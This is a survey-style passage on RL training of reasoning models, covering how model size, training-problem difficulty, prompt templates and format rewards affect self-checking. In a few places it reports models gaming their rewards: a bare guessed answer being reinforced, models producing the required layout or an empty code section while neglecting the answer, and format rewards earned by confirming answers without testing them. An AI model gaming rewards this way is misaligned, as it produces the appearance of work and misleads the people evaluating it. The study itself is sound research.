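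Experiments on very small models also suggest that reflection helps only when models check their reasoning accurately enough. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) covers transformers with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters that learned to verify their own reasoning on two tasks, including Sudoku. Reflection improved accuracy in all the 4- and 16-million-parameter models. The 1-million-parameter models did not benefit when verification was an accept-or-reject decision, because they made too many verification errors. Among models trained with GRPO, those that could reflect usually reached higher accuracy on hard problems than those that could not.

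These transformers are at least 30 times smaller than the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and their training included verification from the start. Their results support the explanation, but they don't show where a threshold would lie for a language model.

Among larger models, more parameters don't always bring better checks. In the planted-error test by Kou and colleagues, revision markers before RL separated wrong steps from right ones slightly better in OLMo-3.1 32B Think ($d'$ of 0.97) than in OLMo-3 7B Think (0.82). After RL, the 7B model scored higher, at 1.02 against 0.86 for the 32B model. The two models belong to slightly different releases, so they differ in more than size.

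Size may also matter more for discovering a way of reasoning than for using it. *Ring-Zero* fine-tuned the 104-billion-parameter base model on solutions from an RL-trained expert, apparently the trillion-parameter model. The fine-tuned model scored 86.2% on AIME 2024, 15 points more than the same base model after its own first stage of RL and 3 points less than the larger model after that stage. Llama-3.2-3B responded similarly when Gandhi and colleagues taught it to backtrack. In both cases, the smaller model could use reasoning that it had not found through RL alone, although the *Ring-Zero* comparison measured only accuracy.

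### What else changes with size

In the Qwen series, the main change in behaviour falls between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which is also where Zeng and colleagues switched prompts. They gave the two smallest models a plain question followed by a request to think step by step, and the larger ones a chat-style prompt that also asked for a boxed final answer. They evaluated each model with its training prompt, so the difference in reflection before RL could come partly from the prompt's wording.

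The other two differences are that the 0.5-billion model trained on easier problems than the rest, and the 32-billion model had a KL coefficient ten times as large as the others'. That could have kept its behaviour closer to the base model's, but it isn't needed to explain why its reflection changed so little, since the 7-billion model's reflection also changed little with the smaller coefficient.

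Only the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were trained with the same problems, prompt and KL coefficient. Their starting accuracies are three percentage points apart, so comparing them is a weak test of how size affects reflection.

In Open-Reasoner-Zero, Hu and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model for 1,100 steps, then for 100 more on about 13,000 problems that it had solved in fewer than 4 of 64 attempts, while lowering the learning rate. The scores of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models therefore differ partly because of this extra stage.

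The effect of model size may depend on the pretraining data, even when the reinforcement learning is identical. Models in one family usually learn from similar data, and Zeng and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5's early reflection to the large amount of synthetic text it learned from. A larger Qwen2.5 model may reflect more because it absorbed more of the reflection in that text. In a family whose data contained little reflection, the same increase in size might have no such effect.

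A clean test of the effect of model size would use at least two model families, one with reflection in its pretraining data and one without. Within each family, the prompt, reward, KL coefficient, length limit, number of rollouts and number of training steps would be the same at every size. Researchers would repeat each run several times and measure reflection before and after training with a judge validated against human labels.

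The experiment needs to be run in two versions with different training problems. In the first, every model trains on the same problems. These are harder for the small models, so many of their groups of rollouts may contain no correct answer. In the second, each model trains on problems chosen so that all the models have the same success rate before training. This equalizes the difficulty, but the models no longer train on the same problems. If reflection varied with model size only in the first version, the cause would probably be the models' different initial success rates.

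Researchers could also fine-tune a small and a large model until both checked their work equally often, then run identical RL on each. If checking still increased faster in the large model, a higher starting frequency could not explain the difference, and researchers would next measure how accurate each model's checks were.

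## Task difficulty and the choice of training problems

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the problem. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 64.6% of the MATH-500 problems and Mistral-7B-v0.1 solved 4.2%, so a set that is manageable for one model can be nearly impossible for another. The choice of problems can affect reflection because it determines both how often rollouts on the same problem earn different rewards and whether checking helps the model earn rewards.

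### When a problem reinforces checking

Under GRPO, only a mixed group, in which some rollouts succeed and others fail, gives the model anything to learn. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes eight independent rollouts. All eight succeed with probability $p^8$ and all eight fail with probability $(1-p)^8$, so the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This chance is about 8% at $p = 0.01$, 99% at $p = 0.5$ and 34% at $p = 0.95$. It rises with more rollouts per problem.

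The other algorithms, REINFORCE++ and PPO, depend less on having both successes and failures among the rollouts on a problem. Under REINFORCE++, eight failed rollouts on one problem still get negative advantages if rollouts on other problems in the batch succeed. In PPO, advantages on a problem the model never solves shrink towards zero only once the critic has learned to predict failure. But if no rollout succeeds, neither algorithm can reinforce a correct solution to that problem.

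For checking to spread, it must also raise the chance of success. For example, a model might solve a hard Countdown puzzle 10% of the time without checking and 30% of the time with it, because checking lets it reject wrong equations and try several others. If the model checks in one rollout out of ten, it solves the puzzle 12% of the time overall, and about 64% of its groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. In a large group, rollouts with a check have an average advantage of about +0.55, so training makes checking more common.

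Suppose the model solves an easy puzzle 95% of the time, whether or not it checks its answer. About a third of the groups still contain both correct and incorrect answers, so training on this puzzle changes the model. But the average advantage of the rollouts with a check is zero, so the reward doesn't favour checking.

Harder problems therefore favour reflection only up to a point. If a model checks its answer with fixed accuracy and retries at most once, the benefit is greatest when a single attempt succeeds half the time.

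### Matching the problems to the model

Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by training Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen2.5-7B separately on their easy, medium and hard sets. The easy set combines GSM8K with level 1 of MATH.

Mistral did worse the harder its training problems were, and on the hard set its training collapsed, with responses growing much longer and no gain in accuracy. Qwen, by contrast, did best after training on the hard set. With easier problems, its accuracy was lower and its responses were shorter, and on the easy set its responses shrank during training.

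Each model's accuracy before training gives a rough idea of how many mixed groups it could have had.

| Base model | Problems | Accuracy before training | Largest possible share of mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | GSM8K | 21.2% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | MATH-500 | 4.2% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 88.2% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 64.6% | 97% |

The last column is a maximum because it treats all problems in a set as equally difficult. If a model always solves some problems and never solves others, fewer groups are mixed. Zeng and colleagues also measured these accuracies by having the model always pick its most likely token, whereas training rollouts use random sampling.

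#### Why hard problems can do harm

Mistral's share on the hard set was probably well below 29%, since that set leaves out the two easiest levels of MATH. Zeng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lack of positive feedback, but the few groups with a success more likely caused the damage, because groups in which every rollout fails would barely change the model on their own. When one rollout out of eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and that of each of the others is −0.38, so a single lucky response has a large influence.

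Experiments on other models support this explanation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) covers several base models, including Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is RL on answers that a program can check.) Before training, the team sampled eight responses to each problem and classed a problem as hard if none were correct. GRPO on the hard problems raised accuracy least, and GRPO on medium ones raised it most. Training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on a set that also included the hard ones.

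The team then trained on one problem at a time, using ten from each class. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. A few hard problems also helped, but many lowered accuracy, sometimes below that of the base model. In one harmful case, the model answered a geometry problem with only "\boxed{40}" and no reasoning, and GRPO reinforced the guess because it happened to be right.

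The problems classed as "hard" here vary widely in difficulty, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time still fails all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. The hard problems became more useful for training when they were made easier to solve. The team replaced a number in each problem with an unknown, supplied the original answer and asked for the missing number. After training on these versions, the model scored 68.4% on MATH-500, compared with 65.0% after training on the originals. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, a difference of only three problems out of 30. The rewritten set was also larger, because one problem could yield several new ones.

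Hard problems can also lengthen responses without improving the reasoning. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a small model that already wrote long chains of thought. They chose four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response received the same negative reward, and the responses grew longer as the loss fell. Under common PPO settings, a longer wrong response has a smaller average loss per token. With GRPO, the policy loss on unsolvable problems stayed at zero, and the KL penalty made the shortest responses even shorter. When the model was trained on problems it solved at least occasionally, responses became shorter while accuracy held steady or improved. Growth in response length on a very hard training set is therefore poor evidence of reflection.

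#### Why easy problems can shorten responses

A shortage of mixed groups explains Qwen's shorter responses less convincingly, because up to 63% of its groups on GSM8K could have been mixed. The model was already right 88% of the time, so a more likely explanation is that it had few errors to correct by checking.

Measurements of a model's internal activity fit this account. The 2026 study of sample difficulty used a sparse autoencoder, which splits that activity into separate features, and scored each feature by how strongly it responds to words typical of reasoning. Training on easy problems shortened responses, strengthened features for direct answers and basic calculation, and weakened features for deliberation. Medium problems strengthened features linked to verification and to drawing conclusions. These features may accompany reflection, but the study did not count how often the model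 checked or revised its work.

Zeng and colleagues reported only accuracy and response length for the three problem sets, so their comparison does not show that Qwen reflected more when it trained on hard problems. In their main run on the hard set, Qwen's responses grew while its reflection barely changed, so some of the extra length could be longer solutions. Mistral still rarely checked its work after its main run on the easy set, so suitable problems were not enough to produce reflection. The two models also had different prompts, and Liu and colleagues found that the effect of a question set can depend on the prompt template.

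Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses did not lengthen on the hard set. Its small context window explains this better than Zeng and colleagues' suspicion that even those problems were too easy for it. The model began with 63.6% on MATH-500, almost the same as Qwen2.5-7B, whose responses did lengthen on the hard set.

### Mixing easy and hard problems

Hard problems become easier as a model improves, so no fixed level of difficulty stays suitable throughout training. Xie and colleagues trained on Knights and Knaves puzzles with three to seven characters, using all the sizes together. The table shows how often their model solved puzzles of each size. It also gives an estimated share of mixed groups, assuming eight rollouts per puzzle and equal difficulty among puzzles of the same size.

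| Characters | Solved before RL | Solved after RL | Mixed groups before | Mixed groups after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 99% | 98% | 8% |
| 4 | 25% | 94% | 90% | 39% |
| 5 | 11% | 92% | 61% | 49% |
| 6 | 6% | 91% | 39% | 53% |
| 7 | 2% | 80% | 15% | 83% |

The contrast between right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle comes mostly from small puzzles at first and mostly from large ones by the end. If the habits that solve small puzzles also help with larger ones, training on a mixture of sizes works as an automatic curriculum. The results are consistent with this, since accuracy also rose from 1% to 67% on eight-character puzzles, which were not in the training set.

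Xie and colleagues also tested a curriculum. One model trained on three-character puzzles first and then moved up one size at a time, while another trained on all sizes at once. The curriculum produced slightly higher test accuracy in the middle of training, but the difference was too small to justify the added complexity. In their introduction, they write that a well-designed curriculum "always outperforms" random order, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. The test did not measure reflection.

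In the main run, the average response grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens over the first 1,000 steps, and Xie and colleagues saw more reflection and exploration of alternatives as responses lengthened. They did not compare reflection on small and large puzzles, so the growth cannot be attributed to puzzle difficulty. Training on puzzles also raised the model's scores on the AIME mathematics competition by 125% and on the AMC by 38%, relative to its starting scores. It is unknown whether the model checked its mathematics more often.

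#### Filtering and enlarging the collection

Hu and colleagues filtered Open-Reasoner-Zero's problems by pass rate, which removed many that would have produced no mixed groups. But a pass rate depends on the model that attempted the problems, so a problem of moderate difficulty for their largest model can be too hard for their smallest to solve.

They also left out multiple-choice questions and proofs, which their scoring program could not grade reliably. Excluding multiple-choice questions also benefits reflection. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so training would often reinforce responses that contain no useful reasoning.

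Hu and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data by comparing the 7,500 training problems from MATH with larger sets. The largest set had 30,000 problems according to their text but 57,000 according to the accompanying figure. More data led to higher rewards and longer responses, whereas training on MATH soon reached a plateau.

Open-Reasoner-Zero's collection is larger and also includes problems from AIME, olympiads and online forums, so harder or more varied problems could explain the gain. Less repetition could also explain it. At 128 problems per step, a run uses each problem in a set of 7,500 about 17 times in 1,000 steps, and by then the model may solve many of them every time. The full collection of 129,000 lasts for about 1,000 steps without repeats. Adding data does not always help, though. In a separate test, training on English problems alone was more stable and gave better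 final performance than training on a mixture of English and Chinese.

Hu and colleagues added a final training stage for the 32-billion-parameter model to improve it on its weakest problems. The model had solved even the easiest of these only 3 times in 64. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is only 32% with eight rollouts but 95% with the 64 that Open-Reasoner-Zero uses, which makes such problems much more practical to train on. Hu and colleagues counted reflection keywords in the main training run but not in the data comparisons, so they did not measure how the larger collection or the harder problems affected reflection.

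### How the kind of task shapes reflection

Two tasks can be equally difficult for a model and still reward different habits. Pan and colleagues saw this in TinyZero, where the model learned to try combinations and check them against the target on Countdown, but learned to split the product into parts and add them up on multiplication. To multiply 47 by 36, for example, it could calculate 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add them to get 1,692.

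The difference makes sense because Countdown requires a search, and the model can check each attempt against the target in the prompt. Multiplication has a reliable procedure with no dead ends, so careful execution helps more than trying alternatives. The prompt also contains no number to compare the product with, and repeating the multiplication to check it takes as much work as doing it the first time. Pan and colleagues described these behaviours but did not report how common they were.

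Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, found a similar pattern across eight puzzle tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each task separately, without first fine-tuning it on reasoning. They read some of the responses and found that, on most tasks, the trained model gave straightforward solutions with no backtracking. On Countdown the model did backtrack, but it often restarted the whole calculation instead of finding the error.

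The model never solved a Sudoku before training, and its reward during RL stayed at 0.1, the amount given for the right format. An outcome reward cannot reinforce backtracking if no attempt succeeds, even on a task like Sudoku, where backtracking might be especially useful because there are far more dead ends than in Countdown.

Cai and colleagues then wrote artificial solutions with a fixed number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last correct step. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions before RL, and the table shows its final accuracy. In ARC-1D, the third task, the model has to work out a rule that transforms one row of cells into another.

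| Task | Before any training | No wrong turns | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-1D | 1.8% | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Countdown | 0.4% | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |

They conclude that harder problems require more backtracking. But the model's accuracy before training was close to zero on all three tasks, so its success rate alone does not explain why the tasks benefited from such different amounts of backtracking. The structure of the tasks explains this better. ARC-1D can be solved with a small set of rules, while a Sudoku grid offers several candidates for each of 30 to 60 empty cells. The Sudoku results for this model are also erratic. Those for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model are steadier, at 11.8%, 20.8%, 32.1% and 28.0%.

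A theoretical result in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) helps explain why dead ends matter. The paper treats reasoning as a search for a path through a graph. A model fine-tuned on shortest paths may not learn how to leave a dead end, and its search can then take exponentially long. During RL, the model enters dead ends in its own attempts and learns to back out of them efficiently. The proof concerns a simplified model, but it suggests that problems with tempting wrong turns train backtracking better than problems that only require a long calculation.

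Training on a single task can also change how a model expresses reflection. In Schmid's Countdown run, the model reasoned in full sentences for about 200 steps, with remarks such as "Hey, wait". It then switched to listing combinations and noting the result of each, such as "too low". Its success rate was about 40% at the switch and 50% by step 450. As with Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model, fewer written comments need not mean that the model tested fewer combinations. Schmid suggests several possible causes, including that training only on Countdown pushes the model towards the most efficient way to solve it.

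*Vero* (2026) offers a more systematic comparison, using a model that reasons about images. It trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on different categories of visual task and labelled the behaviours in the model's reasoning. Training on science and mathematics produced an elevated rate of backtracking (0.48), while training on grounding, which means locating things in an image, more often suppressed introspective behaviours. Differences in the starting model can't explain these results, since it was the same throughout, but the categories may differ in difficulty as well as in kind.

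### Studies that count reflection directly

Most tests of how the difficulty of training problems affects a model measured accuracy or response length. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 count reflection directly, but they either follow training on one set of problems or compare sets that differ in more than difficulty.

Two studies report increases in reflection. In *SynLogic* (2025), the share of responses with reflection words rose as models with 7 and 32 billion parameters trained on logic puzzles, and their average response length reached about 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, respectively. In *DeepMath-103K* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model showed more of the four behaviours that Zeng and colleagues track as it went through zero RL on deliberately difficult mathematics. By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B barely changed when Zeng and colleagues trained it on MATH. Harder problems could explain the difference,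 but neither *SynLogic* nor *DeepMath-103K* trained a second model on easier problems under the same conditions.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) compares training on a single problem with training on a set of 1,200. The team counted "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" in responses to test problems. With one training problem, these words became more common, especially after about 1,250 steps. With 1,200 problems, they became slightly less common. Response length moved in the same direction as the word count in both cases.

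This compares training on one problem with training on many, not easy problems with hard ones. The late rise in reflection words is also hard to attribute to checking that improved answers, because the model had already overfitted its only problem. Once nearly every rollout is correct, the outcome reward provides almost no signal, so some other part of the training may have caused the rise.

RL can also reduce the use of reflection phrases. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) tested two small Qwen models, using 256 responses to each MATH-500 question. The trained models used substantially fewer reflection phrases than their base models, and their correct answers contained fewer than their wrong ones at every difficulty level.

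The difficulty of the test problems also matters. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that finished reasoning models from three families use more reflection words as problems become more complex. Its list of reflection words includes "but" and "however", so part of the increase may come from longer explanations. Even so, a count of reflection words in training rollouts could be higher on a hard set than on an easy one before RL has changed the model. To isolate the effect of the training problems, researchers have to give every trained model the same test problems.

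## Prompt templates

The prompt template also affects how hard a problem is for a base model. Its wording influences whether the model answers and what kind of answer it writes, and therefore which behaviours RL can reinforce.

DeepSeek's template, usually called the R1 template, is the basis for several others. It describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks and then answers, and it names a pair of tags for each part. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team prescribed only this structure because instructions about the content of the reasoning would have interfered with observing how it developed by itself.

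The table paraphrases the main templates. A system message is a preliminary text that tells a chat model how to behave.

| Template | Text around the problem | Where the model takes over |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks, then answers, with tags for each part | After the label "Assistant" |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | R1's text, plus an order to use the answer tags and a note that a program will extract the boxed answer | After an opening "think" tag |
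| Logic-RL | System message with R1's instructions and a request to state each character's identity in the answer tags | After an opening "think" tag, as the team recommends |
| Qwen-Math | Markers that separate the turns of a chat, with a request to reason step by step and box the final answer | At the start of the assistant's turn |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, simple | The labels "Question" and "Answer" | After "Let's think step by step" |
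| No template | Nothing | Directly after the problem |

SimpleRL-Zoo's complex prompt is almost the same as the Qwen-Math template, except that the request to reason step by step is in the user's message instead of the system message. None of these templates contains an instruction for the model to check its work or try a second approach.

### What a template does

A base model continues text, so it may not follow a mathematics problem with a solution. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which the untrained DeepSeek-Math-7B received a problem about seven integers whose smallest and largest average 42. The model added an instruction to find all multiples of 3 and 4, then a marker for a new chat turn, instead of solving the problem. A suitable template makes an answer the most natural continuation.

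Liu and colleagues measured this effect on their six base models by posing the 500 MATH questions with the R1 template, the Qwen-Math template and no template. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was an attempt to answer the question, regardless of quality. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than with none. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question even without a template.

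A template also influences which style of writing the model reproduces from pretraining. The model predicts what usually follows text like the prompt, so a prompt that resembles a worked exercise tends to produce a worked solution. If the template looks unlike anything that preceded good solutions in the pretraining data, the model can fail to show abilities it has.

This happened to the two Qwen2.5-Math models that Liu and colleagues tested. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks before any RL.

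| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Four worked examples before the question | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| No template | 33.1% | 38.2% |

On MATH-500, the larger model solved 69.0% of the problems with no template and none with the R1 template. It clearly knew the mathematics. The scores don't show whether the R1 template disrupted its reasoning or only stopped it from giving answers in a form that the scoring program could read. (The paper lists 0.2% for this model on AIME 2024 with no template, probably a misprint for 20%, because the average of 38.2% is correct only with the higher figure.)

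If Alibaba did pretrain these models on questions joined to answers, as Liu and colleagues suspect, a bare question would be the prompt most like their training data. Liu and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.2-3B fits this explanation. They started with a public version of the model that had extra pretraining on mathematical web pages from FineMath, and trained a copy of it further on questions joined to solutions. Before RL, the FineMath model averaged 6.0% and the copy only 0.1%. After RL with the R1 template, the FineMath model reached 14.8% and the copy 20.7%. If the scores before RL also come from the R1 template, as seems likely, the copy learned mathematics from the joined pairs that it could not use under that template until after RL.

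Changing the template does not always change a model's style. Xie and colleagues considered Qwen2.5-Math-7B as a starting model for Logic-RL, but it kept writing Python code blocks, which conflicted with the required layout. Removing the system prompt and penalising certain kinds of formatting did not fully solve the problem.

### How a mismatched template inflates gains

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each of the three templates on each of four question sets. The largest set had 57,000 varied competition problems, and the others had 12,000 problems from MATH, 8,000 from GSM8K and 2,000 basic arithmetic problems from ASDiv. The model reached an average accuracy of about 40% with every template when trained on a suitable question set.

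The apparent gain from RL was about 32 percentage points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen-Math template and 7 without a template. Before RL, the model already scored 33.1% without a template, so about 25 of the 32 points gained with the R1 template only recovered accuracy lost by using that template.

The effect of the question set also depended on the template. With the R1 template, the model plateaued lower when trained on narrow question sets. With the Qwen-Math template, training on GSM8K gave the best final accuracy, even though its grade-school problems are much easier than the test problems. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model has more to learn through RL when the template is badly matched, which requires broad coverage, whereas with a well-matched template RL can reinforce reasoning that already works. A shortage of correct answers is unlikely to explain the difference,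 because the narrow sets include the easiest problems. However, the sets also differ in size, so a run on ASDiv repeats each problem far more often than a run on the largest set.

All these runs measured accuracy, so they do not show whether the choice of template changed how often the trained model checked its work.

#### Choosing a fair baseline

The best model that Liu and colleagues trained started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, used the Qwen-Math template and reached 51.4%. That is 24.9 points above the untrained model with the same template, but only 13.2 points above the untrained model with no template.

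*Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case. One prompt told Qwen2.5-7B to draw on examples that the prompt did not contain. Before RL, this prompt lowered the model's average on five benchmarks from 40.6% to 26.1%, mainly because the model scored zero on a coding test, where the scoring program could not parse any of its output as code. After RL, the average was 47.6%, which is 21.5 points above the pre-RL score with the prompt and 7.0 points above the pre-RL score without it.

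Using the same prompt to test the base and trained models can favour the trained model, which was trained with that prompt on thousands of problems, while the base model may never have seen anything like it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses the same prompt for both models to make the comparison fair, and Zeng and colleagues also test each base model with its training prompt. Liu and colleagues also report the base model's best score, which separates some of the adaptation to the prompt from better reasoning.

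Measurements of reflection need the same precaution. If a mismatched template makes a base model reply with irrelevant text, the model has no work to check, and RL can then seem to have created reflection. This could have affected Mistral-Small-24B, the strongest candidate for a model in which RL did create reflection. Zeng and colleagues trained and tested it with the complex prompt, whose markers come from Alibaba's chat models rather than Mistral's. Before RL, the model still solved 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems with this prompt, so it was usually trying to answer, but a different prompt might have led it to check its work more often.

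#### The effect on early training

A template that lowers the model's starting success rate also reduces the feedback available early in training. With eight rollouts per problem, a model that succeeds 20% of the time produces both right and wrong answers on about 83% of problems. If the template lowers its success rate to 2%, that share falls to about 15%.

A good template can have the opposite effect. *P^2O* (2026) used an automatic prompt optimiser to write templates for problems that a model found hard. It compared six rollouts on each bare problem with six that used the optimised template. The templates raised the average reward most on problems where all six bare rollouts had failed, and restored the differences in reward between rollouts that GRPO needs.

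Chance explains part of this improvement. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all six attempts about 74% of the time, and six new attempts with the same prompt would include at least one success about 26% of the time. The comparison also measures rewards, not reflection, and a template could help the model solve hard problems by suggesting a useful method without making it check its work more often.

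### Complex prompts and the opening "think" tag

In preliminary experiments, Zeng and colleagues found that weaker base models often responded to the complex prompt with a lot of irrelevant or nonsensical text early in training, which made training unstable. They therefore used the simple prompt for four of their ten models. They did not publish a comparison of the two prompts on the same model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

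The complex and simple prompts differ in several ways that could matter. The complex prompt contains chat markers, requires a boxed answer, and asks the model to reason step by step. The simple prompt instead places "Let's think step by step" after the label "Answer", as the first words of the response. A base model that is poor at following instructions can still continue from those words.

Xie and colleagues recommend ending the prompt with an opening "think" tag, which they say makes it much easier for a base model to follow the instructions. The response then begins inside the reasoning section, so the model doesn't have to produce the tag itself. Hu and colleagues did the same in Open-Reasoner-Zero and found that even the untrained model was likely to format its responses correctly.

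Starting the response inside the reasoning section also discourages the model from skipping the reasoning and answering directly, a shortcut that Xie and colleagues saw early on. However, the model could still fill the section by repeating the question or writing a placeholder such as "thinking process here".

The evidence for the tag itself is mostly practical experience. Xie and colleagues reported no comparison of runs with and without it, and their main run started from an instruction-tuned model, which needs less help with the layout. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also began some responses with a reasoning tag. They report that this made training converge faster, but they report no separate measurement of the effect.

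*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) includes an example showing that a model can produce a reasoning section without finishing its reasoning. The problem asks for the smallest positive *a* for which all the roots of $x^3 + ax^2 + ax + 1 = 0$ are real. Before RL, Qwen2.5-32B considers 1 and −1 as possible roots inside the "think" tags and rejects both, although −1 is a root for every value of *a*. It then sets up a condition on *a*, writes that it will find the minimum, and closes the section without doing so. After RL, the model finds the correct answer, 3, and writes "Let's double-check" before looking for a smaller value.

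### Whether a template can produce reflection

A prompt that asks the model to check its work could act much like fine-tuning on reflective examples, by giving RL more checks to reinforce from the start. If the checks did not help, RL would not favor keeping them, even if the prompt still asked for them.

There is little direct evidence on whether including a request for checking in the training prompt affects how often models check their work. Two teams included such a request but did not report how often the trained models checked their work. Another team compared rates of verification and backtracking under different training prompts, but did not ask for either behavior in any of them.

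#### Asking for checks in the prompt

In the closest test, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B with two prompts, both ending with an opening "think" tag. The short prompt was close to the R1 template. The long one added instructions to verify current steps, correct errors and revisit earlier steps, along with recommended phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "double check". The other settings were the same, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty.

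The smaller model reached higher test accuracy with the short prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model of this size struggles to follow complicated instructions, which is consistent with the instability Zeng and colleagues saw. The larger model reached similar accuracy with both prompts but wrote shorter responses with the long one.

The team interprets the shorter responses as more efficient reasoning and recommends the detailed prompt. But response length does not show whether the model checked its work less often or checked just as often and wrote less of everything else. Counting revision markers would not show this either, because the detailed prompt supplies those words and the model could copy them without reconsidering anything.

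The same uncertainty affects another run by Chen and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-32B used words such as "verify", "double check" and "wait" more often as RL progressed. They report the run's hyperparameters, model and data, but not which of the two prompts they used. If they used the detailed prompt, some of these words were already in it.

#### Prompts for other styles of reasoning

Taveekitworachai and colleagues measured behaviour more directly. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 30,000 mathematics problems, once with each of five prompts. The prompts asked the model to reason, plan, write code, recall relevant knowledge or use examples that were not provided. Each prompt had its own tags and a reward for using them. A language model then labelled verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining in the responses.

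A training prompt can shape how a model reasons with little effect on reward or response length. Both followed almost the same course in all five runs, but the model trained to plan wrote numbered plans, and the one trained to recall knowledge began with definitions and formulas.

The trained models generally reflected less, showing less of the four behaviours than the untrained model did when given the same kinds of prompt. The rates of these behaviours did not track accuracy. None of the prompts asked for checking, so these results do not rule out that asking for it would work.

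Models can also follow the form of an instruction without serving its purpose. With the coding prompt, Qwen2.5-7B often solved the problem in ordinary language, then added a code section containing only a comment that no code was needed. With the planning prompt, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to produce the right layout but neglected the answer. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 49.4% to zero. Half of the reward was for the layout, so the prompt was not the only cause.

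#### A separate section for checks

Lu and colleagues' method mixes templates within a single run, with every rollout on a given problem using the same one. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they used 13 templates. Some were like R1's or Qwen-Math's, while others included instructions to check the work, look for errors and put this verification inside "check" tags. Each template with special tags had a matching format reward.

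The trained model adapted to the template. In a printed example, it solves the same problem under three templates and adds a tagged verification step only when the template asks for one. When the team removed the format rewards but kept the templates, the model largely ignored the formatting instructions, including the request for a separate check, and wrote ordinary free-form solutions.

In the run without format rewards, the untrained model may have followed the instruction so rarely that RL had few checks to reinforce, so the run does not show that checking was useless. A tagged section also does not show that the model would have detected a mistake, because the model can earn the format reward by confirming its answer without testing it.

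Mixing templates raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on five benchmarks to 45.2%, compared with 42.6% for Lu and colleagues' GRPO run with a single template. They did not repeat the mixed-template run without the checking templates, so the gain could come entirely from the variety of prompts. When they tested the trained model under different templates, its accuracy was about the same with each, and no single template stood out as the source of the improvement.

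## Rewards for following a format

A template describes the layout a response should have, and a format reward trains the model to use it. When Lu and colleagues removed the format rewards, their model largely ignored the formatting instructions in its templates. But a format reward competes with the reward for a correct answer, and the replications differ widely in how much weight they give to format.

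### What each project rewards

In Logic-RL, Xie and colleagues add a format score to an answer score. The format score is +1 if the response follows the layout and −1 if it does not. The answer score is +2 if the response identifies every character correctly, −1.5 if it gets any of them wrong, and −2 if the program cannot find or read an answer.

Tencent Technical Engineering's *Reproduction and Analysis of DeepSeek R1/R1‑zero Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a note on rerunning four replications, reprints part of the scoring code. When the format is wrong, the program skips the answer check and gives −2 for the answer. A correct solution in the wrong format therefore scores −3 in total, which is lower than the −0.5 given to a wrong answer in the right format.

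The same note shows that the SimpleRL team's January 2025 experiment gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a response without a boxed answer. For SimpleRL-Zoo, the team dropped the format rule and scored only correctness.

The table lists the total score for each kind of response. The last column gives the relative weight of the format, which is the points a response gains for the correct format alone divided by the additional points it gains for a correct answer.

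| Reward | Right answer, right layout | Wrong answer, right layout | Wrong layout | Weight of format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo, format test | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 |
| Logic-RL | 3 | −0.5 | −3 | 0.71 |
| SimpleRL, January 2025 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.33 |
| TinyZero | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, main runs | 1 | 0 | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | No format rule |

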